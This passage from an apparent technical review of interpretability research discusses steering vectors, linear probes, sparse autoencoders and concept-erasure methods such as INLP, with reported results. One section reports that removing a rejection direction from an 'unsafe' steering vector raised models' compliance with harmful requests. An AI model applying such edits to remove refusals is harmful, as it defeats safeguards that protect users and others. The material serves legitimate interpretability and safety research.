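In Llama and Qwen, the average cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.90. With $c = 0.90$, the specific part has $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ of the vector's length and 5% of its squared length. In OLMo, the cosine was 0.85, so the specific part has 7.5% of the squared length. These two values give the 5–8% range that Xu and Sun report. A stronger dose increases the shared part along with the specific part. To add a specific part as long as the original vector, a researcher would have to multiply a vector with $c = 0.90$ by about 4.5, which would also add a shared part about 4.4 times as long as the original vector.

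For small edits, the ratio also predicts the result of the test. Let $g$ be the direction in which the Kantian score rises fastest relative to the utilitarian score. An edit of size $\alpha$ along $v_K$ then shifts the balance towards Kant by $\alpha\, g \cdot (s+d)/r$, and the same edit along $v_U$ shifts it towards utilitarianism by $-\alpha\, g \cdot (s-d)/r$. The average is

$$\overline{\mathrm{Spec}} \approx \alpha\,\frac{g \cdot d}{r} = \alpha \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}\;\, g \cdot \hat d,$$

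where $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length one. The shared part has dropped out. With $c = 0.90$, the pair has only 22% of the specificity of an equally large edit along $\hat d$ alone.

The shared part was not neutral between the theories, so it matters that this part drops out. Added alone at its natural size, it moved the answers towards Kant by between a seventh and a third as much as prompting did. A random vector of similar size also moved them towards Kant, by about a tenth as much as prompting. A researcher who tested only the Kantian vector could have mistaken this shift for a successful edit.

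To find out what the shared part was, Xu and Sun compared it with the shifts from other instructions. Its direction was closer to the shift from a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to the shift from a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it. Its cosine with the part shared by an economic and a legal perspective was about 0.7, so it may not be specific to ethics. It seems best described as a request to apply some framework.

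The same construction worked better for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosine between the two vectors in each pair was between 0.2 and 0.5, so if they had equal lengths, the specific part would make up 25% to 40% of the squared length. Each vector moved the answers towards its own tone. At twice their natural size, the pairs had a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28, or 0.18 to 0.27 according to the second evaluator. Vectors from paired instructions can therefore be specific, and the test can detect this specificity.

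Overlap explains why the two ethical vectors behaved alike, but it doesn't fully explain why neither worked like an instruction. Xu and Sun also steered along the direction separating the theories, without the shared part. At its natural size, this recovered only about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random vector as large as the framework vectors. Stronger steering recovered between a quarter and four tenths before the answers deteriorated too much. Xu and Sun suggest that an instruction keeps acting from its own place in the text, and that an edit at the final position cannot replace this effect.

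Vectors that overlap don't always have similar effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.601, but steering with the "nervous" vector changed carelessness only 18% as much as nervousness. The effect on a second property depends on how strongly the later layers respond to each part of the vector, so cosine similarity can suggest which other properties to test but can't replace measuring the effect on them.

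### Discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem earlier, when designing tests. A mathematics test made up of long word problems also tests reading. Its scores may agree well with those of other mathematics tests, which is convergent evidence that it measures mathematical ability. But if two pupils are equally good at mathematics and the better reader reliably scores higher, the test fails on discriminant evidence, because its scores also depend on reading ability. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished these two kinds of evidence in 1959.

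Discriminant validity requires that the mathematics score not depend on reading when mathematical ability is held fixed. The scores for mathematics and reading can still be correlated, because the abilities may really go together. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applied the requirement to probes. Accuracy can't show whether a probe meets it because, as in the example with $t$ and $n$, a score can contain a nuisance and still classify every example correctly.

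Klein's main measure uses pairs of texts in which an edit changes the nuisance $N$ and leaves the target $T$ alone:

$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in the score when only } N \text{ changes}}{\text{average gap in the score between the two values of } T}.$$

A value of 0 means no net effect, and 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target would. Klein counts a change as positive if it goes in the direction predicted by the correlation in the training data.

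The data included restaurant reviews with separate labels for service and food, biographies of surgeons and nurses, and Amazon product reviews. For the restaurant reviews, human writers had changed the opinion of the food but not of the service. A language model edited the other texts, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then checked the edits, and Klein used only those that passed both checks. The share that passed ranged from 41% for food edits to 93% for gender edits.

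For each combination of target and nuisance, Klein trained 70 kinds of ordinary linear probe, including difference-of-means and logistic probes at seven depths, on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, the target and the nuisance agreed 90% of the time. The table gives the range of $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one.

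| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Writing in the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

With Qwen, rewriting only the comments on the food moved the "service" score by at least half the gap between bad and good service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06. The most accurate restaurant probes all responded strongly to changes in service, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. A strong response to the named concept is therefore not enough to show that a probe ignores other concepts. Across settings, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and its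 sensitivity to the concept it should ignore ran from −0.61 to +0.38, so choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably avoid that sensitivity.

The two Amazon nuisances help to show that the probes' sensitivity came from the correlation in Klein's training sample. In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation is about twice as common when the opinion is negative, while first-person writing is equally common either way. If the probes had picked up whatever naturally accompanies a negative opinion, they should have been more sensitive to negation. With the same 90% agreement in the training data, however, typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

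Training on balanced data removed most of the net effect in the biographies and the Amazon reviews. It was less successful for the restaurants, and the reason is geometric. Suppose $h = Tu + Nw$, where $T$ and $N$ are each 0 or 1 and $u$ and $w$ are vectors of length one. With balanced data, the difference-of-means vector is exactly $u$. Changing $N$ from 0 to 1 still changes the score $u \cdot h$ by $u \cdot w$, while changing $T$ changes it by 1, so

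$$\mathrm{CF}_N = u \cdot w,$$

which is the cosine between the two directions. The earlier example put the two components at right angles, so balancing was enough. In the restaurant reviews, Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the service and food directions. A logistic probe can tilt away from the food direction and avoid much of the problem, but a difference-of-means vector has no way to do so. If a researcher steers with it, any reading along the food direction will rise as well.

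To choose better probes, Klein also tried scoring the candidates only on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food. For Qwen, this cut the sensitivity to food from 0.69 to 0.54 and to gender from 0.22 to 0.13. When the candidates included probes from which Klein had erased the nuisance direction, the figures fell to 0.34 and 0.03. The average drop in accuracy was at most 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This method requires labels for the nuisance, so it can't reduce sensitivity to properties that nobody has labelled.

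Two further language models judged that between 12% and 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or its strength, altered a fact, or damaged the text. Klein measured only what the probes' scores track in a text and did not steer the models. A high $\mathrm{CF}_N$ shows that a direction mixes two properties, but not which of them would change behaviour.

### When the nuisance is part of the design

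Training data is harder to balance when the concept cannot be presented without the nuisance property. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, separated two properties of moral questions: whether a question appeals to a rule or to consequences, and whether the correct verdict is that the act is acceptable. Every combination was equally common in the training data. Shi found a direction for each property in three models, and each direction had at most a negligible correlation with the other property.

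This is good evidence that the rule-or-consequence direction does not simply encode the verdict. It could still encode the wording of the questions, because the rule questions began "Given the social rule that" and the consequence questions "Considering the outcomes". The probe classified every test question from the same templates correctly, but so did simple classifiers that only counted words. On 32 newly written questions, the probe got 19 right and a list of keywords got 24, where guessing would get 16. When Shi trained a probe without one group of questions whose two versions began almost identically, its accuracy on that group was 52%.

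Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, also found that their probes partly relied on surface features of the benchmark templates. Shi appropriately concludes only that the models are sensitive to the style of a moral question. Steering along the direction changed the models' verdicts, but steering along a direction for the characteristic words of each style might have changed them too.

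### Splitting a vector into purer parts

If a vector is a mixture, researchers often try to separate its components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts.

Early attempts to break steering vectors into features fed the finished vectors into autoencoders trained on ordinary activations. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why this can mislead. They decomposed a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and a vector of zeros. The two strongest features were the same for both, with activations of 95.04 and 36.34 for the steering vector and 89.06 and 35.94 for the zeros. The steering vector was so much shorter than a normal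 activation that the output mostly reflected constants built into the autoencoder. These autoencoders also allow only positive amounts of each feature, but a steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another can contain negative amounts. Of the features active on the corrigibility examples, 51.2% were stronger on the negative examples.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoided the mismatch by training an autoencoder on differences between activations. They paired each activation from the positive examples with a similar one from the negative examples, subtracted the two, and learned 16 directions from the results. This split a vector contrasting biomedical answers with general ones into separate parts for cell signalling, medical treatment, disease and talk of research studies.

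The most informative experiment by Hiramatsu and colleagues used an "unsafe" vector, computed from very harmful answers minus safe ones. Adding it should have made the models comply with more harmful requests, but in three of the four combinations of model and layer, compliance stayed the same or fell. They found that the vector included directions for rejecting requests, perhaps because harmful subjects tend to appear alongside warnings that they are illegal. At layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, the compliance score was 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the full vector, and 0.352 after they removed a rejection direction from it. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.015, 0.014 and 0.084. Removal made little difference at the later layers.

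This is strong evidence that the original vector contained parts with opposing effects. It is weaker evidence about what the parts represent, because a language model chose each part's name by comparing steered answers with unsteered ones. Each name therefore depends on the part's behavioural effect, as the name of the whole vector might have.

Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the split is not unique either. Allowing 128 directions instead of 16 increased the number of usable parts of the unsafe vector from 7 to 33. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, gave parts with similarly consistent effects but different meanings. Some of the apparent purity also came from filtering, since randomly chosen differences that passed the same filter were more consistent than the full vector in five of seven comparisons. The autoencoder's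 directions were more consistent than these random differences in six of the seven, and it supplied nearly three times as many usable directions.

Steering with a feature that responds to only one concept may still change several. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and found features that mostly responded to one of these. They then steered with the best feature for each concept and divided the change in that concept by the summed changes in the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder, so the unintended changes together tended to exceed the intended one. They measured these changes with probes at the final layer, and if those probes mix concepts, the ratios may overstate the unintended changes.

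Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. That makes combined edits predictable, but it does not make either edit specific, since two features can each change both tense and sentiment and still have additive effects.

How specific an edit looks also depends on the inputs used to test it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to reduce needless refusals and answers unfaithful to their sources. The edits largely preserved fluency, unrelated abilities and closely related behaviour on ordinary tests, but consistently failed to preserve the related behaviour when the inputs changed. Tests of a purified vector could miss the same failure if they only use examples like those that produced the vector.

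## Directions that read a concept and directions that change behaviour

Balanced data can keep some nuisance variables out of a vector, but researchers still have to choose among directions. They may find that the direction that best detects a concept changes behaviour little when they steer with it, and that the one with the largest effect on behaviour detects the concept poorly.

### Two directions from the same data

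The difference-of-means vector, written $\Delta\mu$ here, does not depend on how widely activations spread around the two averages. A good detector must account for this spread, because a large gap between the averages does little to distinguish the groups if the examples within each group vary just as much.

The standard solution is the discriminant direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. Here $\Sigma$ is the within-group covariance matrix, which describes how much each component varies and how the components vary together. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better.

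Take $\Delta\mu = (1, 3)$ and $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 9)$. The second component has the larger gap, 3, but its standard deviation is also 3. The first has a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the two are equally informative. The discriminant shrinks the second component accordingly:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \left(\tfrac{1}{1}, \tfrac{3}{9}\right) = \left(1, \tfrac13\right), \qquad \cos = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot \tfrac13}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10/9}} = 0.6.$$

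If the distributions are normal, a random example with the concept would score higher than a random example without it 84% of the time along $(1, \tfrac13)$ and 78% of the time along $\Delta\mu$.

If the later layers respond only to the second component, steering by one unit along $\Delta\mu$ moves that component by 0.95, and steering by one unit along the reading direction moves it by 0.32. If they respond only to the first component, the two numbers swap. Which direction steers better depends on the later layers, so it can't be determined from the activations and labels alone.

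When components are correlated, the discriminant can also include a component that doesn't differ between the groups. Let $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$, with both variances equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between the components. The discriminant is then proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. Subtracting the second component improves the probe because it cancels some of the noise in the first. But steering along the discriminant would also push down the second component, even though it doesn't change with the concept.

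### Probing and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured both uses along a continuous family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

A large $\lambda$ gives $\Delta\mu$, and a smaller one gives more weight to the covariance. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions, and on sentiment, using Yelp reviews. They compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction could appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

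Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where $\tau$ is the average variance per dimension within a group. At that value, a random example with the concept outscored one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for $\Delta\mu$. Steering worked best with directions much closer to $\Delta\mu$, at $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment used somewhat different texts for probing and steering, so they repeated it with matching texts. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a fraction of the effect of $\Delta\mu$.

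| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The figure of 1.30 is mostly due to a weaker $\Delta\mu$, whose effect in Gemma fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the prompt no longer included an instruction. Even then, the best steering direction was closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probe was. With the original texts, it was also closer in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

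The exact location of the best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first beat $\Delta\mu$ by 27–56%, but with matching texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer correctly, the best probe steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$ in two of the three models.

$\Delta\mu$ steers better, but part of its effect may come from a nuisance variable, so better steering does not show that it is the truer representation.

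### Promoting the answer words

A vector can also change an answer without changing anything the model has worked out about the question. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by an output matrix with one row for each word or piece of a word. The results, called logits, determine the probabilities of the possible next words. Leaving out a rescaling step, adding $\alpha v$ at the last layer changes the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" by

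$$\alpha\,(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot v,$$

where $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the two rows. The question doesn't appear in this expression. If the change is 3 and the model was evenly split between the two words, "yes" becomes about 20 times as likely as "no", whatever the question. An edit at an earlier layer can have the same effect, because later layers add to the residual stream and may leave the inserted vector largely in place.

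In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether a second statement followed from a first or contradicted it. Given "Alice is married to Bob", for example, the model should reject "Alice is married to Alice". The model missed all 4,957 contradictions. They then subtracted its average activation on failures from its average on successes and added the result near the end of the network. This raised accuracy on the contradictions to 100%.

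Any edit that made the model always answer "contradiction" would have scored 100% on those questions. Yuan and Vlachos therefore also applied the vector to questions where the second statement followed from the first. Accuracy on these fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called most of them contradictions too. On the contradictions alone, adding a constant to the logit of the "contradiction" label worked just as well as the vector.

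The timing of the edit supports the same conclusion. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, and steering only at the label produced the full gain, while steering only during the reasoning produced none. It is less clear why the vector favoured "contradiction", since the unsteered model had succeeded only on the other kind of question.

Promoting a word can improve the reasoning that follows it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that make models better at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt, they recovered about three quarters of the gain. Most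 of the vector's benefit therefore came from one opening word, although a researcher might have called it a reasoning vector.

### Predicting which vectors will work

How closely a concept aligns with the output matrix also predicts well whether steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. The paper scores each concept by how often the lens ranks the correct word first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, a concept's best score at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

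A probe's accuracy at a layer did not predict whether steering there would work. One probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In the same model, a vector for replacing London with Paris did nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

Concepts with a score of zero contribute to these correlations almost automatically, since their steering effects are also near zero. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two models, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in three others. The outcome was also the probability of a single next word, which a vector aligned with the output matrix should raise. A vector that promotes the word "Paris" would look the same on that measure as one that changes where the model locates Big Ben.

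But output promotion can't explain every successful vector. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by comparing activations on prompts with and without worked examples. In 10 of 72 task-model combinations, steering succeeded even though the correct answer was rarely among the logit lens's ten most likely words at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

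Nadaf took these lens readings without steering, so they don't show by themselves how the vectors worked. But a single vector produced a different capital for each country, and it could not have done this by promoting one fixed word. Passing the vectors through the output matrix also gave mostly meaningless fragments. The later layers must have used the vector to compute the answers. The vector could encode the task of naming capitals or some other effect of seeing worked examples.

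### Mathematical concepts

Some vectors for mathematical concepts are better at detecting the concept than at making a model produce it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* distinguishes a concept's reading vector, computed from average activations on texts about it, from its writing vector, the direction that most strongly raises the probability of its name. For emotions with single-word names, the cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in the other. For mathematical concepts, the medians were only 0.02 and 0.01.

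Adding a reading vector with strength $\alpha$ moves the activation along the writing vector by only $\alpha$ times their cosine. At a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, the reading vector must be added with 50 to 100 times the strength to promote the concept's name as much as the writing vector would, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. In the larger model, an emotion's name typically ranked between 20th and 40th among all the words promoted by adding its reading vector. For most mathematical concepts, the name ranked roughly 16,000th to 29,000th.

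The useful range of strengths was correspondingly narrow. The researchers took texts about one concept and steered towards a broader concept that includes it. This worked in the larger model only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 times the length of a typical activation, and in the smaller model the range began at 0.36. Within that range, adding the vector raised the frequency of the broader concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. The name almost never appeared on unrelated prompts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?"

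Even when steering changed the reading, it hardly changed the text. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model used as a judge detected no difference in the text. When the researchers instead added one sentence about the concept to an unsteered text, without naming the concept, the reading rose by only 0.15 and the judge detected the difference. A higher reading after steering is therefore weak evidence that the text has become more about the concept.

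The models' activations contained more information about these concepts than the concept vectors captured. A probe trained on statements about other structures could tell true statements from near misses, such as the claim that $S_3$, the group of permutations of three objects, is abelian. It scored about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger, where 0.5 is chance. The concept vectors scored between 0.44 and 0.67 at separating objects that belong to a structure from those that don't. A vector built from membership questions and read at the object's name scored 0.82 to 0.89 on such questions. This vector was also a difference of means, so the concept vectors scored poorly because of the texts the researchers chose, the position they read and what they subtracted.

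### Looking for the concept among autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to check a vector's name without looking at behaviour. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write an autoencoder's two steps as

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $a$ lists the strengths of the features in the activation $x$, $\sigma$ prevents negative strengths, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Each feature has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which detects it, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which writes it back into the activation. If a steering vector represents a concept, one might expect that concept's feature to be prominent in the autoencoder's decomposition of the vector.

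In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors line up with the features for their concepts, using 950 concepts and four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The matching feature was among the 20 most closely aligned with the vector at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance for any combination of method and layer. The features that did line up with vectors mostly concerned formatting and syntax. Vectors trained directly to change the output had the largest behavioural effects and were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts.

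This could mean that the vectors don't carry their concepts, but the problem may also lie in the autoencoder features. Autoencoders can misrepresent steering vectors, as Mayne and colleagues showed in a test with a vector of zeros. An autoencoder may also lack a feature for the concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an engineer who looks for an honesty feature and finds none.

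A feature's name can also be misleading if researchers choose it from the texts that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues found that features which activate clearly on particular input words rarely promote those words in the output. One feature in Gemma activated on the word "primary", but strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". Another promoted words about hair without activating on them, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Selecting features by their effect on the output raised the average steering score at one layer from 0.293 to 0.546. So a vector that promotes a concept's words might not match the feature that detects the concept.

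Some searches have succeeded. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports using a different method of decomposition to find several abstract features for refusal in the model Phi-3 Mini, and steering the model with combinations of them. It also reports "truthful" features extracted from vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Single features of this kind responded most strongly to the correct answer on 56.1% of multiple-choice questions. This doesn't refute Shukla's result, because finding some meaningful features in a vector is easier than finding one named in advance.

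Running the same search on ordinary activations from texts about each concept, as a positive control, would help to decide between the explanations. If the search found the right features there but not in the steering vectors, the problem would more likely lie in the vectors, though the autoencoder could still decompose them incorrectly because of their unusual size and negative components. If the search also failed on the ordinary activations, its failure on the steering vectors would be little evidence about the vectors themselves.

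### When steering has no effect

Researchers can also miss a concept by taking activations from the wrong layer or token. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes hundreds of concepts that seemed impossible to steer until the researchers changed one or the other. A single vector may also be too crude to capture a concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links weak steering to training pairs whose activation differences point in different directions, so that their average represents few of them well.

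Sometimes steering towards a concept changes the output little because the output already expresses that concept. In an example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering towards "service" raised the share of service-related autoencoder features from 4.41% to 15.91%, but the text stayed much the same because it already mentioned service.

If a small edit has no effect, this shows only that $\nabla M \cdot v$ is near zero for that vector, layer and measure, where $M$ is the measured behaviour. The model may still use the concept along another direction, or in a way the measure doesn't capture. A large effect requires only that part of $v$ align with $\nabla M$, and that part may be an answer word's row in the output matrix.

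Function vectors steer strongly in the question format that produced them, but vectors for the same concept can have little in common across formats. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. Most of each vector therefore can't be a representation of the concept that the two formats share.

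## Removing a concept and losing other information with it

Researchers can also test whether a model needs a concept by erasing it from the model's representations until their probes can no longer find it. If the model needs the concept, its performance should then fall. But performance can also fall because the erasure removed other information.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT, an early Google language model trained to fill in hidden words. They wanted to know whether BERT uses grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, when it predicts words. For each property, they took these steps:

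1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and project again, until a classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and count how often it predicts the right word.

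The repeated training and projecting is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A classifier has one weight vector per label, so each round removes many directions when a property has many labels. Grammatical roles, such as subject and object, had 41 labels, and 18 rounds removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space.

Removing that much could harm any model, so as a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In another control, they added the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer, which should restore performance if the activations had lost only the property. The table gives the percentage of words predicted correctly. Without any edit, it was as high as 94% because the input in this experiment included the word BERT had to predict.

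| Property | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property removed, labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Word class, 45 labels | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Word class, 12 labels | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

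Elazar and colleagues concluded that grammatical role, word class and entity type matter for predicting words, and that phrase boundaries do not matter at this point in the network. Probes had predicted all six properties with accuracy well above that of always guessing the most common label, but a probe's accuracy on a property was almost unrelated to how much removing that property hurt word prediction.

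### Why a drop is ambiguous

The case for grammatical role is much weaker than it appears from the 87-point fall, since removing random directions alone caused an 82-point fall. For the 12 word classes, random removal caused a fall of only about 4 points, compared with 32 for removing word class, so general damage can't explain most of the 32-point fall, though the loss of a property correlated with word class could. Elazar and colleagues mention that a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, and a classifier for the role can use position too.

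Elazar and colleagues gave the labels back to account for such correlates, but retraining the output layer raises accuracy even when the removal has not lowered it, as with the phrase-start labels, where accuracy reached 97.0%. A full recovery therefore shows that the labels can make up for the lost information, which, as they acknowledge, may have included unrelated properties.

The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more informative. In a version of the experiment with hidden words, removing word-class information cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while accuracy after random removal was 84%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". A model without word-class information would make this kind of mistake, so the result meets Harding's requirement that performance get worse in an expected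 way.

A removal with no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may still use the concept. The phrase-boundary result came from the last layer, where BERT may already have finished using the information. Removing phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7 reduced accuracy when the words were hidden. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues kept the words visible and removed word class from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

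### Probes that remove the wrong thing

INLP depends on each classifier's direction representing the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the direction may not represent it, even when the property is easy to detect.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(m, p)$. The sign of $m$ gives a person's profession and the sign of $p$ gives their gender. The model predicts profession from $m$ alone. The data contain people at $(0.5, 1)$, $(-0.5, -1)$ and the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 3)$.

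A gender probe could use $p$ and ignore $m$. But the classifiers in INLP choose the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. Using $p$ alone gives a margin of 1. Using the direction $(1, 2)$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, because $m$ and $p$ have the same sign in the two nearest examples. The probe therefore also uses profession, even though this can't improve its accuracy.

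Projecting out $(1, 2)$ changes the profession coordinate to

$$m' = m - \frac{m + 2p}{5} = 0.8m - 0.4p.$$

The model's prediction of profession now depends on gender. Two people with $m = 1$ used to get the same answer, but now the one with $p = 3$ has a value of $-0.4$ and the one with $p = -3$ has a value of $2$. The projection hasn't removed gender either. All that remains of the activation is a multiple of $2m - p$, whose sign still gives the gender of the four outer people. Another round of INLP removes this combination and leaves nothing, so the model can no longer predict profession.

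Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe will rely partly on the task's features whenever those features happen to separate the examples nearest the decision boundary by concept. In the worst case, the probe relies only on those features, and the first projection damages them but leaves the concept intact.

Their proof assumes that the concept and the task occupy separate coordinates, so they also ran experiments without this assumption. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, which gave the classifiers no reason to use it, and then applied INLP. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was negation, defined as the presence of words like "never" and "nobody". Removing negation should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used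 for INLP. On two tasks using tweets, accuracy fell below 60% when the concept was correlated with the task label in that data.

Stopping INLP early did not reliably fix the problem. In a synthetic task where the concept and the answer agreed 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped after seven rounds of removal. By then, changing the concept in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before removal began.

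A researcher using amnesic probing could wrongly conclude from the lower accuracy that these classifiers relied on the concept. Removing random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because random directions would rarely include so much of what the task needs. Giving the concept labels back might reveal it, since information that a classifier never used shouldn't restore its performance. But this check can fail when the concept and the answer are strongly correlated. If the labels match the answer 90% of the time, a retrained output layer could reach 90% accuracy from the labels alone.

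Canby and colleagues object that earlier critics tested whether a model could be retrained to use a removed property, not whether the existing model used it. That objection doesn't apply to these experiments, because Kumar and colleagues kept the classifiers fixed during removal.

Correlation also makes it unclear what completely removing a concept should achieve. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language in which "go" appears only in the singular, as "goes", and "walk" appears only in the plural. Anyone who knows which verb was used then also knows its number. To remove all information about number, a researcher would also have to remove the information that distinguishes "go" from "walk".

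Guerner and colleagues therefore break the correlation by evaluating a removal on artificial combinations, pairing the part of one activation that is supposed to carry the concept with the remainder of another. They then check whether the concept part contains all the information about the concept and nothing else, and whether the remainder contains all the other information and nothing about the concept.

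### Removing the answer itself

The opposite failure appears in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), which used an inference task. Each example replaces a noun phrase in a sentence, and the model judges whether the new sentence follows from the original. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see a dog" doesn't imply "I didn't see an animal". According to theory, the model needs to know only how the two nouns are related and whether the context, such as a negation, reverses the inference.

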